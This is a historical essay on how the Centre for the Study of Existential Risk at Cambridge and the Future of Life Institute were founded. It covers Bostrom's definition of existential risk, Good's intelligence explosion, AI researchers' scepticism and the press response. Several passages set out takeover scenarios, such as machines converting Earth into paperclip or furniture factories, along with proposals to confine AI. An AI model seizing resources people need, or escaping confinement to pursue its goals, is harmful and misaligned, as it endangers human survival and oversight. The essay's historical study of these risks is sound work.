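# The Founding of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, 2012–2014

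## Who worked on existential risk before 2012

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre of the University of Cambridge, England. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn announced it in November 2012. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an independent American nonprofit. The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded it in the Boston area in March 2014 and launched it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that May. Both organisations work on dangers that could end human history, and both gave artificial intelligence (AI) a prominent place among them from the start.

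By 2011 scientists had been warning the public about nuclear extinction for more than half a century. A much smaller circle, mostly outside universities, had spent about a decade writing about machines more intelligent than people. The two bodies of work overlapped a little, but the older one was much more respected, and AI researchers wanted little to do with the newer one.

### What counts as an existential risk

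The usual definition of existential risk comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly they hurt them. Victims can recover from an "endurable" harm, such as a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) or the thinning of the ozone layer (global). A "terminal" harm, such as a fatal crash (personal) or genocide (local), kills them or cripples them for good. Bostrom reserved the word "existential" for global terminal risks, whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

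Bostrom did not count a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, though he noted that it might be terminal for the cities it struck. He added that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. He drew the distinction because people have learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents through repeated experience, and they cannot learn that way from an event nobody survives.

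Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Endgame Philosophy*, object that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so pushed violence on a planetary scale into a lesser category. The word "potential" in his definition raises a second difficulty. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, and only one of them, sudden extinction, would be familiar to somebody who worried about nuclear war. In another, people survive but can never develop into "posthumans", beings whom technology has raised far above present human limits. The remaining two concern posthuman civilisations that turn out badly. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace this approach to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and to a form of utilitarianism on which a larger happy population is always better. A reader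 can reject both views and still fear extinction, but both influenced the definition.

Bostrom ranked the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct in rough order of probability, and offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and somebody switches it off third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He conceded that some would find it frivolous to list the simulation scenario beside nuclear war.

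### AGI and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Nobody had built AGI by 2011. Each program of the time did only one job, such as playing chess or ranking search results.

The argument that AGI might be dangerous starts from a paper by I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people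 need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The writer Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*.

Good was enthusiastic about ultraintelligent machines. His opening sentence said that human survival depended on building one early, and he expected it to happen before 2000. Later writers kept his reasoning but focused on his condition that the machine be docile enough to control. Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does this without malice, because it is enormously capable and its goal gives it no reason to spare people.

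Sceptics could fairly point out that the argument gives a reason to expect each improvement in intelligence to lead to further improvement, but no reason to expect any particular speed. If each increase in intelligence is harder to achieve than the one before, the process could be slow or stall.

Good's paper appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a series of technical surveys. The University of Cambridge's writers made the small mistake of saying it appeared in *New Scientist* in their article about CSER, part of which survives in Afflictor's *This Machine Would Be The ‘Last Invention’ That Mankind Will Ever Make*.

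### The scientists' tradition

The older line of work began with scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes how they founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago, publishing the first issue four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They believed that an informed public would force politicians to behave responsibly, and the University of Chicago's president, Robert Hutchins, supported them. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, the wife of a project scientist, drew the Doomsday Clock for the magazine's cover, with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved them to three minutes in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and the clock has served as a public gauge of danger ever since.

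In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Two years later Russell and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, started the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. Beard and Bronson credit the conferences with laying groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Bronson was running the *Bulletin* when she wrote this and Beard worked at CSER, so neither was an impartial judge of what scientists worried about such dangers can achieve. The Nobel committee, however, had already awarded Rotblat and Pugwash the 1995 Peace Prize.

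In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan tried a more public method, describing "nuclear winter" in the mass-circulation magazine *Parade* before his paper with four co-authors came out in *Science*. In their models, soot from burning cities blocked the sunlight and crops failed across the world. Colleagues criticised him for going to the public first, and the models were primitive even by the standards of the day. Yet the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later told Ronald Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. The models probably would not have had that effect if Sagan had been unknown.

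Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal since 1995, continued this tradition in *Our Final Century* (2003). He put the odds that present civilisation would survive to 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty", and he considered engineered diseases, nanotechnology, physics experiments and AI as well as nuclear war. Beard and Torres judge the number to be "of little scientific or academic value", and it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated it. They also grant that it drew both the public and scholars to the subject. Rees covered much of the same ground as Bostrom, but in a book for general readers and as one of the best-known scientists in Britain.

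### The Singularity Institute and FHI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school as a teenager to teach himself, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the United States in 2000 with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. (Beard and Torres give 2005, which is when the institute moved to Silicon Valley.) Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the development of AGI, but he became convinced that an AGI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity and redirected the institute to that problem. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave its aim as reducing "the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". The institute relied on donations and had no university backing. In 2013 it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

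Its readers came from a few overlapping groups. Many were transhumanists. Some were "singularitarians", who expected machine superintelligence to transform the world. They called this event the Singularity and wanted to bring it about safely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was the most famous singularitarian writer, and he was far more optimistic than Yudkowsky had become. Others belonged to the "rationalist" community around the website LessWrong, where Yudkowsky and his readers wrote about how to reason better and about the risk from AI. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came to the subject by reading Yudkowsky.

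The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave these ideas a base at Oxford University. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, describes how Bostrom, by then a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, won over James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who was planning a large gift to the university. The gift, made in 2005, exceeded £70 million and was the largest in Oxford's history at the time, but FHI received only enough to pay a few people for three years. One of Bostrom's first hires was Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist he knew from the Extropians, an online transhumanist community that also included Yudkowsky.

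FHI's early work was mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, including an EU-funded project on cognitive enhancement. Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote a paper on what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer. Catastrophe was a second theme. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that ranged from asteroids to totalitarianism, and he later published with Yudkowsky. He and his colleagues wound down the work on enhancement and turned towards AI only in the early 2010s, as machine learning improved.

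Bostrom's staff did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the ordinary academic way. He wanted clever people to be free to think about questions that had no settled method. Ough's account, which relies largely on the staff's recollections, makes the place sound exhilarating. But the contracts were temporary, and researchers who neither teach nor publish much in journals have few ways to persuade other academics that their field exists.

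### Why AI researchers kept away

The best evidence from the time comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened the panel in 2008, and AAAI expressly asked it to consider the prospect of machines matching or surpassing human abilities. The 25 participants named in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun, all leading figures. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

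Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel was equally doubtful about a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It also suggested explaining to people and organisations how unlikely such outcomes were.

Part of the explanation was that Horvitz and Selman attributed the radical forecasts to futurists, novelists and film-makers. They named Kurzweil but did not mention the Singularity Institute or FHI. The pace of the field also mattered. The biologists of 1975 had suddenly gained new powers over genes, whereas AI scientists, in the chairs' words, found their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Their robots could barely see, so an intelligence explosion seemed remote to them. They also feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention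 from nearer problems they considered neglected, such as privacy, criminal use of AI, and liability when an autonomous system causes harm.

About five years later, Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them "too alarmist".

The report is more useful as a record of opinion than as an argument. Horvitz and Selman gave no reason for the low probability except the slow pace of progress, and they did not count how many panel members held each view. The panel was divided on whether to dismiss the subject. Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and estimate how likely it was, and the group as a whole saw value in methods for checking what complex computer systems might do. A researcher at the Singularity Institute could have endorsed that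 last recommendation. The two sides agreed more about what to study than about how much to worry, but hardly anyone was in a position to bring them together.

### What the newer groups lacked

The Singularity Institute and FHI had both found donors, but they still had trouble getting specialists to treat their question as an ordinary scientific one.

A permanent university post could help a subject outlast the enthusiasm of a single patron. Its holder can spend a decade on a problem, supervise doctoral students and send them to jobs elsewhere. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was based at a university but had little of that permanence.

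Unlike a gift, a peer-reviewed grant requires other experts to agree that the question is worth asking and that the applicant could make progress on it. In 2011, a young computer scientist who worked on keeping advanced AI under control risked their career, whatever the merits of the work. A grant would have made the topic look much more like normal research. The AAAI panel had called for related studies, but its interim report did not fund them.

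Newspapers, governments and university administrators listen to famous scientists, as they had to Einstein in 1955 and Sagan in 1983. Rees could bring that attention to anyone he worked with, but he could not give them authority within AI. The panel's members had discounted the warnings partly because they came from outsiders, and to a computer scientist an astronomer is an outsider too. The physicists who founded the *Bulletin* had never faced that objection, because they had helped build the bomb.

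## How three founders proposed a centre at Cambridge, 2011–2012

Before 2012, the people most worried about AI had little academic standing, and the eminent scientists who warned of human extinction were mostly concerned with other dangers. Huw Price, a philosopher who worked on the nature of time, introduced Jaan Tallinn, who had joined the first group, to Martin Rees, who was among the most eminent of the second.

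### Tallinn, Price and Rees

Tallinn grew up in communist Estonia and helped to create Kazaa and Skype, which changed how people used the internet. Kazaa, from 2000, let people copy files from one another's computers, and by some accounts it carried more than half of all internet traffic at its peak. Skype, from 2003, let people call each other for free. This biography comes from a moderator's introduction to Tallinn's talk *Why Now?* (2012) at the Singularity Summit, a conference where Tallinn had been speaking since 2010. The moderator added that Tallinn described himself as a hacker, entrepreneur, investor and physicist.

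Tallinn came to AI risk around 2009 through Yudkowsky's essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Good's idea of a machine that keeps improving itself won him over. He decided where to help as an investor would, by looking for a serious problem that other people undervalued, and concluded that threats to the whole species were the most undervalued. He may have been receptive already. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, counts him as an adviser and leading donor from 2007. It dates his gifts to the Singularity Institute from 2010.

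Huw Price had directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney and written *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (Berggruen Institute, *Huw Price*). In 2011 he was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. In his *New York Times* essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) remarked that Russell had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war.

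That summer Price and Tallinn both attended a conference in Copenhagen and happened to share a taxi to the dinner, according to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015). The host was almost certainly the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), a physics grant-maker that Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre had founded in 2005, because Tallinn spoke at its Copenhagen conference on 30 August 2011. The next day, a physicist who had been in the audience described the talk in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn had said he had no doubt that people would soon build an AI superior to themselves, and that he wished more people would think about the risk.

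In the taxi, Price asked Tallinn what he did these days. Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay attention to the danger from AI, and he mentioned his own odds of dying from it. Price later gave two versions of the remark. In Price's essay, Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the centre, Tallinn felt in his pessimistic moments that an AI accident was the more likely cause. Both estimates are startling, since heart disease and cancer each kill roughly one person in five in rich countries. Price did not say how Tallinn had arrived at his estimate. He wrote that he had yet to see a strong case for being quite so pessimistic, and that Tallinn himself was not always so gloomy.

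Price already knew of the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he was impressed that someone with "his feet so firmly on the ground" in the software industry found it urgent and was doing something about it. He was treating Tallinn's career as evidence, which was reasonable up to a point. But Tallinn had made his name in file-sharing and internet telephony, and the leading AI researchers on the AAAI panel had come to the opposite view two years earlier.

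Price and Tallinn met again privately soon afterwards. Price also knew Rees, who was then Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and had been President of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Rees had been warning about dangerous technology since *Our Final Century*, focusing mostly on biology. Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Tallinn and Rees and their circles. He and Rees invited Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge so that all three could meet. Hebden reports that they agreed at that meeting to establish a centre.

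The lecture was probably the one that Loveless (2012) summarised that February in *The Intelligence Stairway* for the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Memex's *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?*, a listener's account of a Tallinn talk on the same theme, lists the stairs. Self-replication led to evolution, evolution to humans, humans to technological progress, technological progress to AGI, and AGI to an intelligence explosion. Tallinn thought that people had largely replaced evolution as the force shaping the future, and that AGI could replace people in the same way. The result might be an ecological catastrophe. He did not know how probable this was, but he argued that it deserved attention because the probability was above zero.

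Tallinn also suggested two remedies in an abstract for a talk to physicists in Canada, which PITP hosted. Developers could try to build "Friendly AI", the Singularity Institute's approach, or they could deliberately confine AI systems to narrow jobs. He considered confinement more practical, and he wanted a safety protocol that would stop developers from producing an AGI by accident.

The listener at Memex enjoyed the performance but wondered whether Tallinn had "ventured into philosophical territory without even a rudimentary map". Price had spent his career in philosophy, and parts of his 2013 essay read like an attempt to lay out the philosophical issues.

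### From the Cambridge Project to the announcement

The founders launched a website in June 2012 under the name Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. Their statement, which The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) reproduced on 29 June, listed possible dangers from AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. They wanted to set up a multidisciplinary research centre inside the university to study and reduce these dangers. They hoped to direct a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and scientific reputation towards the problem.

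AI had brought Price and Tallinn together, but Hebden writes that Rees's influence broadened the project to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate). Rees was the least convinced of the three that AI was a danger. When an interviewer for WNYC Studios asked him for his lowest-probability existential risk, he named the runaway computer, and said he hoped its probability was nil but did not know. The founders never had to settle this difference, because they all believed that hardly anyone was studying any of these dangers.

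Price defined existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom did, to mean roughly catastrophic risks to the human species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. He left out asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions on the grounds that scientists had studied them comparatively well and that they were arguably smaller threats. Rees supported the second point by noting that an asteroid strike is no more likely now than it was for the Neanderthals. Humans have lived with natural hazards for a very long time, which limits how large those hazards can be, but there is no such record for technologies that do not exist yet.

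Price also left humanity's lost "potential" out of his definition, so a person could accept the definition without holding any view about posthumans. He did raise the subject in his essay, where he wondered whether the "we" who came through such a transition would be ordinary people, people with technologically extended minds, or something posthuman.

The project began with eight advisers. Three were at Cambridge: the philosopher Tim Crane, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, and David Cleevely, founding director of the Centre for Science and Policy. The other five were Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers, the geneticist George Church, the law professor Jonathan Wiener and Tegmark. None of them was an AI researcher by profession. Wendy Grossman noted in *Robot wars* (2012), an instalment of her technology column net.wars, that the computer entrepreneur Hermann Hauser had joined by November.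 Stephen Hawking and leading figures in AI were on the board by 2015. Price told Hebden that the founders had chosen extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness".

The university announced the proposal on Sunday 25 November 2012, and the Associated Press reported it the same day in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012). Price observed that Cambridge had recently celebrated its 800th anniversary, and said the aim was to reduce the risk that nobody would be around for its thousandth. The founders planned to launch the centre the following year. So far they had a website, a statement of purpose and a list of advisers, and Rees was still hoping to raise enough money to employ people who could spend much of their time on the subject.

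### The founders' argument about AGI

Price and Tallinn argued that intelligence cannot require more complexity than the brain has, since biology has already made ordinary matter think in a space the size of a skull. Meanwhile, the power of computer chips was doubling every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Price and Tallinn thought it irresponsible to assume that computers would never match or surpass the brain.

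In his essay, Price gave another reason to think that machines could surpass people. Human intelligence evolved under tight constraints. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on a modest supply of energy and survive in a body that moves around a dangerous world, and evolution could only modify what was already there. Engineers work under different constraints, so there is no particular reason to think the human level is the highest possible. Price compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji, a single peak on which people have lived for hundreds of generations. Its height explains why they dominate other species. If technology raises the peak or builds higher ones elsewhere, it will change the one thing that had always stayed fixed.

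The founders suggested that the critical moment might come when computers can write programs and develop technology as well as people can. Good's intelligence explosion could then begin, and people might never catch up.

Price used the example of gorillas to explain why this would be bad for people. He said gorillas are going extinct because people control the environment and arrange it to suit themselves, even though people are not actively hostile to them. An AGI in control of the environment could do the same to humanity. Price told Hui that the danger would come from "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

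He said that nobody could predict with certainty whether any of this would happen, and he took that uncertainty as a reason for research, given how much was at stake. He thought the poor reputation of superintelligent machines as a subject made matters worse. Serious scientists stayed away because the subject sounded like science fiction, so a real risk could go unexamined for purely social reasons. He could think of no better place than Cambridge to give the subject the respectability it deserved.

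### Does more computing power bring more intelligence?

The announcement's argument is weakest where it moves from computing power to intelligence. The brain sets an upper limit on the physical complexity that intelligence requires, but a computer with the raw capacity of a brain still does only what its program makes it do. In 2012 nobody knew what program would turn a sufficiently powerful computer into an AGI, and nobody could work out from Moore's law, which concerns chips, when somebody would find one.

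Price gave a better answer in his essay. He argued that however evolution produced human intelligence, the result can be inspected inside people's heads, and anyone who understands it will also understand, at least in principle, how to build it. He called this "the blow to the head". He aimed a second argument, "the blow from below", at people who expect AI to stall. He said they must specify how far a machine could get, perhaps to the level of a fish or an early mammal, and then name the next thing biology did that no machine could possibly do. Price had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

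These two arguments make it hard to insist that machines can never match people, but they are much weaker against the view that it will take centuries. Price admitted that people might be unable to work out how the brain produces intelligence for the foreseeable future, and that biology might already have reached some fundamental maximum. He asked whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on either possibility. This shifted his argument from what would happen to what people could safely ignore. Specialists disagreed widely about the timing. Even in 2015, Hebden reported, some leading developers expected human-level AI within 30 or 40 years, while others thought it could take as long as 300.

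Sceptics who knew the difficulties at first hand were not persuaded. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, quoted Price's passage about the brain and the grandchildren three days after the essay appeared. He had been working for months on an AI algorithm with an evolutionary element, and he was "not remotely worried". He considered his pessimism about the technology informed but chose not to explain it. The physicist at Backreaction expected slow progress because the hard part would be to make something that runs as reliably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. The blogger therefore expected people to enhance their own intelligence before they built a new one from scratch. One reader objected that a machine could take in the whole of Wikipedia in a few seconds and would not need a childhood.

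### Would an intelligent machine harm people?

The physicist also doubted that a superior intelligence would be dangerous, arguing that life takes so much time and so many resources to create that any truly intelligent being would understand it is precious. In the physicist's view, people destroy life through negligence or stupidity, so the way to survive the AI they build is to make it really intelligent.

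Another reader replied with a thought experiment much like Bostrom's about the mathematical problem. A program for running a paperclip factory becomes more capable than any human but keeps its original goal, and it turns the Earth into paperclip factories even though it fully understands what people value. The physicist answered that a clever optimiser would discover the benefits of diversity, as evolution had. This does not fully answer the objection, because a machine might benefit from having many kinds of factories and still have no use for people.

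Price made the same point with the example of a machine whose simple goal is to produce IKEA furniture. It might work out that it could hugely increase its output by seizing resources that people need to survive. He used the example against those who take comfort in things that computers may never do, such as writing philosophy or appreciating the sublime, because the machine would be no safer for lacking those abilities. Similarly, he advised anyone who complained that "intelligence" was too vague a word to ask what intelligence does. It gives humans far more control over their surroundings than any other species has, and the question is whether machines might come to have even more.

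The comparison with gorillas is imperfect, however, because people will choose the goals of the machines they build, whereas gorillas had no say in what human beings would want. CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012) had already acknowledged this in August. It compared AI to a suspicious package that might blow up, but noted that in this case people have some influence over what is inside. That influence helps only if designers know how to specify goals that remain safe in a very capable machine. The Singularity Institute had been working on that problem for years, and Price did not claim to have a solution.

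### Can a small chance of disaster justify anything?

Tallinn argued that AI deserves attention because the probability of disaster is above zero. On its own, that argument would justify attention to almost any disaster somebody can describe, since almost all of them have some probability. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog, uses the example of demon-summoning. Most readers would think that studying its global risk was a waste of even a little effort, however terrible the outcome.

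A common way to measure a risk is to multiply the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. About seven billion people were alive in 2012, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction came to seven expected deaths, which would justify only modest spending. But if one also counts everybody who would otherwise have been born in later centuries, the number of lives at stake becomes so large that even a minute probability can outweigh every ordinary cause.

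A commenter on the Oxford post suggested that people might ignore any risk smaller than one in seven billion a year, since it amounts to less than one expected death annually. The commenter granted that arguments about future generations could push this cut-off down to absurdly small numbers. At that level, the chance that the analyst has made a mistake is much greater than the risk itself.

Rees and Tallinn defended their case by appealing to everyday precautions. Rees pointed out that people insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. Tallinn compared work on AI risk to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even when an accident is unlikely and even though seat belts occasionally do harm. The comparisons are fair but limited, because insurers know how often houses burn, and nobody had such figures for AGI.

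The Oxford post made a closer comparison, with astronomers disagreeing about whether a large asteroid was going to hit the Earth. Most people would willingly pay for better observations. Even a reassuring answer would be useful, because everyone could then turn to more urgent problems. Experts also disagreed about AI, which is a good argument for the modest amount of research the founders were asking for, but a much weaker one for anything drastic. Price did not think the risk was tiny, either. He saw strong reasons to expect intelligence to escape the limits of biology, and no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through it reasonably well.

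### The argument from respectability

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already made most of the case for worrying about AGI. Price put unusual weight on why scientists would not listen to it. He told Hui that people tended to regard AI risk as "a flakey concern", and that he wanted to push it forward "in the respectable scientific community". Rees also warned WNYC Studios that, with so few people thinking about extreme risks, "flaky scare mongers" could take over the subject and blow it out of proportion.

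The Oxford post called the same habit the "silliness heuristic". People decide very quickly, from surface features, whether a claim is worth their time. They may find it silly because it offends common sense, because nothing practical would follow from it, because low-status people believe it, or because discussing it would cause trouble in their community. Only the clash with common sense bears on whether the claim is true, and common sense is unreliable about things nobody has experienced.

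The post considered several ways for researchers to avoid ridicule. They could give their work a dull name, but then neither the public nor grant-makers would take an interest. They could speak only to important people, but such people are often more afraid of looking foolish than everyone else. They could hide the radical parts of their work, but they would soon be putting their energy into silencing colleagues who mentioned those parts. The post recommended leading people patiently from one sensible proposition to the next, and warned that this might take a lifetime. The Cambridge founders tried a faster approach, recruiting people who were hard to ridicule.

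Scientists have some reason for the habit that Price was attacking, because they cannot investigate every idea and most of the ideas they laugh at are wrong. Ridicule is not evidence for a claim, so Price still needed the rest of his argument to show that AGI was like the disputed asteroid and not like the demons. Famous advisers from other fields also could not answer the AAAI panel's complaint that the warnings came from outsiders.

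By 2015 Price believed the plan was working. He told Hebden that AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic in two years, partly thanks to CSER. But Price had a stake in CSER's success, and many other people had taken up the subject in the meantime.

### How the press and the sceptics responded

Reporters covered the announcement at once, and many wrote about killer robots. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* opened with a picture of the Terminator, the killer machine from the 1984 film. According to the BBC, the researchers had said it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. Price had made the milder claim that it was dangerous to dismiss the concerns when nobody knew how serious the risks were or how soon they might arise. The BBC also left AI out of its list of the dangers the centre would study, naming only biotechnology,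 artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. Working from this list in *Robot uprising to be studied*, a column for a local Canadian paper, Hill found three of the dangers perfectly reasonable and wondered whether the fourth was science fiction, mild paranoia or something worse.

Other outlets covered the story more playfully. HuffPost UK titled its article *Robogeddon*. Maclean's' *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines* called Rees a long-standing "technology alarmist". One of the three "technophobes" was a founder of Skype, though, and Rees later told Hebden that the centre wanted "more and better-directed technology". In The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an English professor who studied superheroes wrote the founders an open letter congratulating them on being willing to look sillier than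 he did.

Some of the coverage was more sober. The Independent's *Will machines kill mankind?* quoted Price at some length, and *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) listed runaway robots alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. But robots dominated the coverage. The Oxford post attributed this to the appeal of the contrast between staid old Cambridge and a wild future threat, and to the Terminator already being everybody's picture of automation gone wrong. Journalists then copied one another, and each version distorted the matter further. The founders had gone to the press partly to rescue the subject from ridicule, but they gave journalists material that made further ridicule easy.

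Rees told WNYC Studios that the robots had given reporters all the ingredients of a good story, and that the generally positive response had amazed him. He concluded that the risks that appeal most to journalists may be the least probable, so academics were needed to decide which deserved attention.

In net.wars, Grossman wrote that she was glad the founders were thinking about existential risks, but complained that killer robots had drawn attention away from everything else on their list. When a radio station invited her to discuss the announcement, the conversation was about robots, although she thought synthetic biology was a much more immediate danger. Nearly all the panellists agreed that nobody had enough evidence to predict when machines might threaten humanity's existence.

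Grossman did see a real threat in autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on fully autonomous ones the week before. She pointed out that partly automated weapons are also risky, even without superhuman intelligence. An operator with seconds to decide will usually accept the machine's recommendation, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In 2009, the AAAI panel had feared that talk of distant catastrophe would distract from nearer problems with AI, and the coverage in November 2012 partly confirmed this fear.

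The LessWrong member who posted *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* found nothing in Price's essay that was new to the community, but thought it interesting that existential risk and AI were getting more mainstream attention.

Rees took the case to scientists in March 2013 with an editorial in *Science*. CSER republished the editorial as *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013). Rees argued that people in rich countries worry too much about minor hazards, such as air crashes, possible carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, and too little about events that have never happened but would devastate the world if they happened once. The financial crisis of 2008 had come as a surprise, he wrote, and real catastrophes could arise just as unexpectedly and do far more damage. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, included the editorial in its first summary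 of news in the field, along with a *Foreign Policy* profile of the Cambridge centre.

Rees granted that some of the scenarios might be science fiction. A closely similar essay on the website Edge described a network of computers developing a mind of its own as a science-fiction scenario. The essay also warned that by 2050 desperate efforts to cope with a cluster of unlikely but catastrophic risks might dominate the agenda of governments. Rees was still making the case in January 2014, when he told the World Economic Forum (2014) that governments and corporations were "in denial" about such risks.

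## How CSER became a working centre, 2013–2015

When newspapers reported on CSER in November 2012, the centre had no premises or long-term money. betterthanwell (2012) collected the coverage in a LessWrong post, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, and remarked that CSER did not seem to have published anything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a project manager at FHI in Oxford, replied that CSER did not yet exist "in a practical sense", because the founders had hired nobody and were still gathering seed money. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, had told LessWrong earlier that year that the centre's output would depend "hugely on who they pick to run the thing", and in 2013 the founders picked Ó hÉigeartaigh.

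### The application to the European Research Council

Soon after the announcement, Price suggested to FHI that the two centres apply for academic grants together. The money would pay for CSER's research programmes and for joint work by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge. FHI agreed, and treated the creation of the Cambridge centre as one of its highest priorities.

In January 2013 they sent their first application to the European Research Council, which funds basic research for the European Union. They asked for five years of funding for CSER's first research programme, under the title "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees and Bostrom were investigators, and they brought in a fourth, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. He was an authority on sustainability and obligations to future generations, so he could connect the new subject to a respected body of economic theory.

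The application got through the first two rounds. In the summer of 2013 the applicants expected a final decision by the end of the year and hoped to hire a full research team the following spring. CSER later reported that the council had ranked the proposal highly but did not select it in the final round. In the comments on his LessWrong post *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the application had always been a long shot, since they were asking for a lot of money for something that was "not a 'traditional' academic discipline". Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council turned down a second application that autumn, though he said its reviewers had also ranked it highly.

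The claim that the application ranked well comes from the applicants themselves, but it is believable because the application had survived two rounds of assessment. Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation also fits what happened next. In August 2015 the European Research Council gave Bostrom a €2 million grant, which the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) describes. Bostrom planned to look for something better than the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from an activity that might do grave harm even if the harm is unproven. The council was evidently willing to fund work on speculative catastrophes when a well-known philosopher presented it as a problem in decision theory. But by then Bostrom had also published a bestseller, *Superintelligence*, and the subject was better known than it had been in 2013.

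The rejection delayed the centre by about a year and a half. CSER's first full-time researcher started in September 2015 instead of spring 2014.

### Seed money, a host and a borrowed manager

While the European application was under review, Tallinn gave the seed money that allowed CSER to open. The gift paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time to write more grant applications. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host the centre and handle its logistics. The Centre for Science and Policy, also at Cambridge, offered contacts in government and help with events.

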